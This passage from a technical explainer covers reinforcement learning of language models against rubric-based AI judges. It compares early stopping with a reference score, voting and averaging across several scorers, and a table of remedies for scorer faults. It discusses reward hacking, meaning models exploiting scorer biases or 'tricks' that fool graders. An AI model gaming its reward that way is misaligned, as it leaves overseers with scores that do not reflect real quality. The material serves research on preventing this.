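Stopping training early limits the damage from any fault that a reference score can detect, though it doesn't repair the fault. In the Rubric Dropout experiment, it would have helped more than dropout. The 8B science model peaked at 67.5% without dropout, ten points above its late average with 50% dropout. Using both would have given 69.8%. These peaks are slightly too high, because the best of 30 noisy checks is partly luck, but luck can't explain a ten-point difference.

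The choice of reference matters. Liu and colleagues designed theirs to check both the judge and the copy that supplies its reward:

$$V=\frac{A+2(1-e)}{3}$$

Here $A$ is the share of the judge's verdicts that are right, and $e$ is the copy's average error as a fraction of the rating scale. The error counts double because training compares two ratings, and both may be wrong.

For a judge with 9 billion parameters, $V$ peaked near step 130 of 200. The table shows what would have happened with more training.

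| Measure | Before training | Step 130 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on difficult criteria | 60.8% | 73.7% | 75.9% |
| Accuracy on complete rubrics | 92.1% | 95.3% | 89.7% |
| Correlation with human ratings of summaries | 0.422 | 0.441 | 0.345 |

A developer who watched only the difficult criteria would have continued to the end and got a judge worse than the original on the other two measures. $V$ detected that the copy's ratings had become less accurate.

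The stopping point is still uncertain. The 95% interval for $V$ at its peak ran from 0.685 to 0.797, so nearby checkpoints may have been just as good. With a larger judge, accuracy on one outside test was 80.6% at the chosen checkpoint and 81.9% at the end of training, so early stopping can lose some real improvement.

Early stopping with a reference scorer can be expensive. Suppose each training step grades 1,000 answers, and every 20 steps a reference scorer grades another 1,000. If the reference scorer costs 20 times as much per answer, the checks cost as much as all the training grades. Fewer checks or smaller samples save money but make it harder to find where the reference score peaks. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty had much the same effect as early stopping. It doesn't require a reference scorer, but someone has to choose its strength.

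A reference score can also fail to show the decline, as HealthBench did in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the strong scorer. A stopping rule for prose should therefore include an overall comparison with an earlier version, made without the rubric.

### Combining several scorers

A program can also have several scorers grade each answer and combine their marks. Suppose one scorer passes 20% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones, as in an earlier example. With three such scorers whose errors are independent, the options compare as follows:

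| Rule | Wrong answers that pass | Right answers that fail | Share of the signal that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scorer | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| At least two of three must pass it | 10.4% | 2.8% | 87% |
| All three must pass it | 0.8% | 27.1% | 72% |

With three scorers, a majority vote keeps the most signal. Requiring all three to agree rejects many good answers, but it is safer against tricks, because a trick has to work on every scorer. If all three make the same mistakes, neither rule is better than a single scorer.

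Averaging also helps only when the scorers don't share the same bias. If only one of three scorers gives a style a bonus of 0.15, the average bonus is 0.05, which is too small to outweigh a quality difference of 0.1, so the better text still scores higher. If all three give the bonus, the average stays at 0.15 and the worse text scores higher.

Repeated votes from one model are a poor substitute for different scorers. Liu and colleagues tried rewarding their judge with a majority vote instead of the copy's ratings. The judge's accuracy on difficult criteria rose from 60.8% before training to 65.3%, then fell to 56.5%, probably because a majority vote rewards a model for the errors it makes consistently.

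There is little recent evidence on training a text generator against a panel of different language-model judges. Older work on trained reward models is moderately encouraging. Eisenstein and colleagues state in the title of a 2024 paper, cited by Yang and colleagues, that combined reward models "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". But three scorers cost about three times as much as one, and Mahmoud and colleagues got a large improvement from a single, more accurate scorer. It is not known whether a panel of cheap scorers would do as well for the same money.

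The table also includes remedies from earlier sections.

| Change | Fault it addresses | Main cost | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric Dropout | Bias on particular criteria, some loss of variety | Noisier updates | Missing criteria, bias across all criteria |
| RubricArmor | Missing or vague criteria | Several model calls per prompt, once | Scorer noise and bias |
| Updating rubrics or scorer | Missing criteria, as answers change | Extra training and grading | Errors in the anchor |
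| Early stopping | None directly, but it limits damage | Reference grading | All faults in the scorer and rubric |
| Several different scorers | Noise, biases they don't share | One grading per scorer | Shared biases, missing criteria |
| Repeated grading | Noise | More gradings | Bias, missing criteria |
| Direct comparison | Ties from coarse scores | More or longer calls | Style bias, which may get worse |
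| Removing duplicates | Lack of variety | Comparing the texts | Bias, missing criteria |
| Reweighting criteria (POW3R) | Weight on criteria that no longer separate answers | Little extra computation | Bias, which may gain weight |
| Length penalty | Bias towards length | Tuning, possible loss of content | Other biases, which may gain influence |
| KL penalty | None directly, but it limits change | Tuning, slower improvement | All faults in the scorer and rubric |
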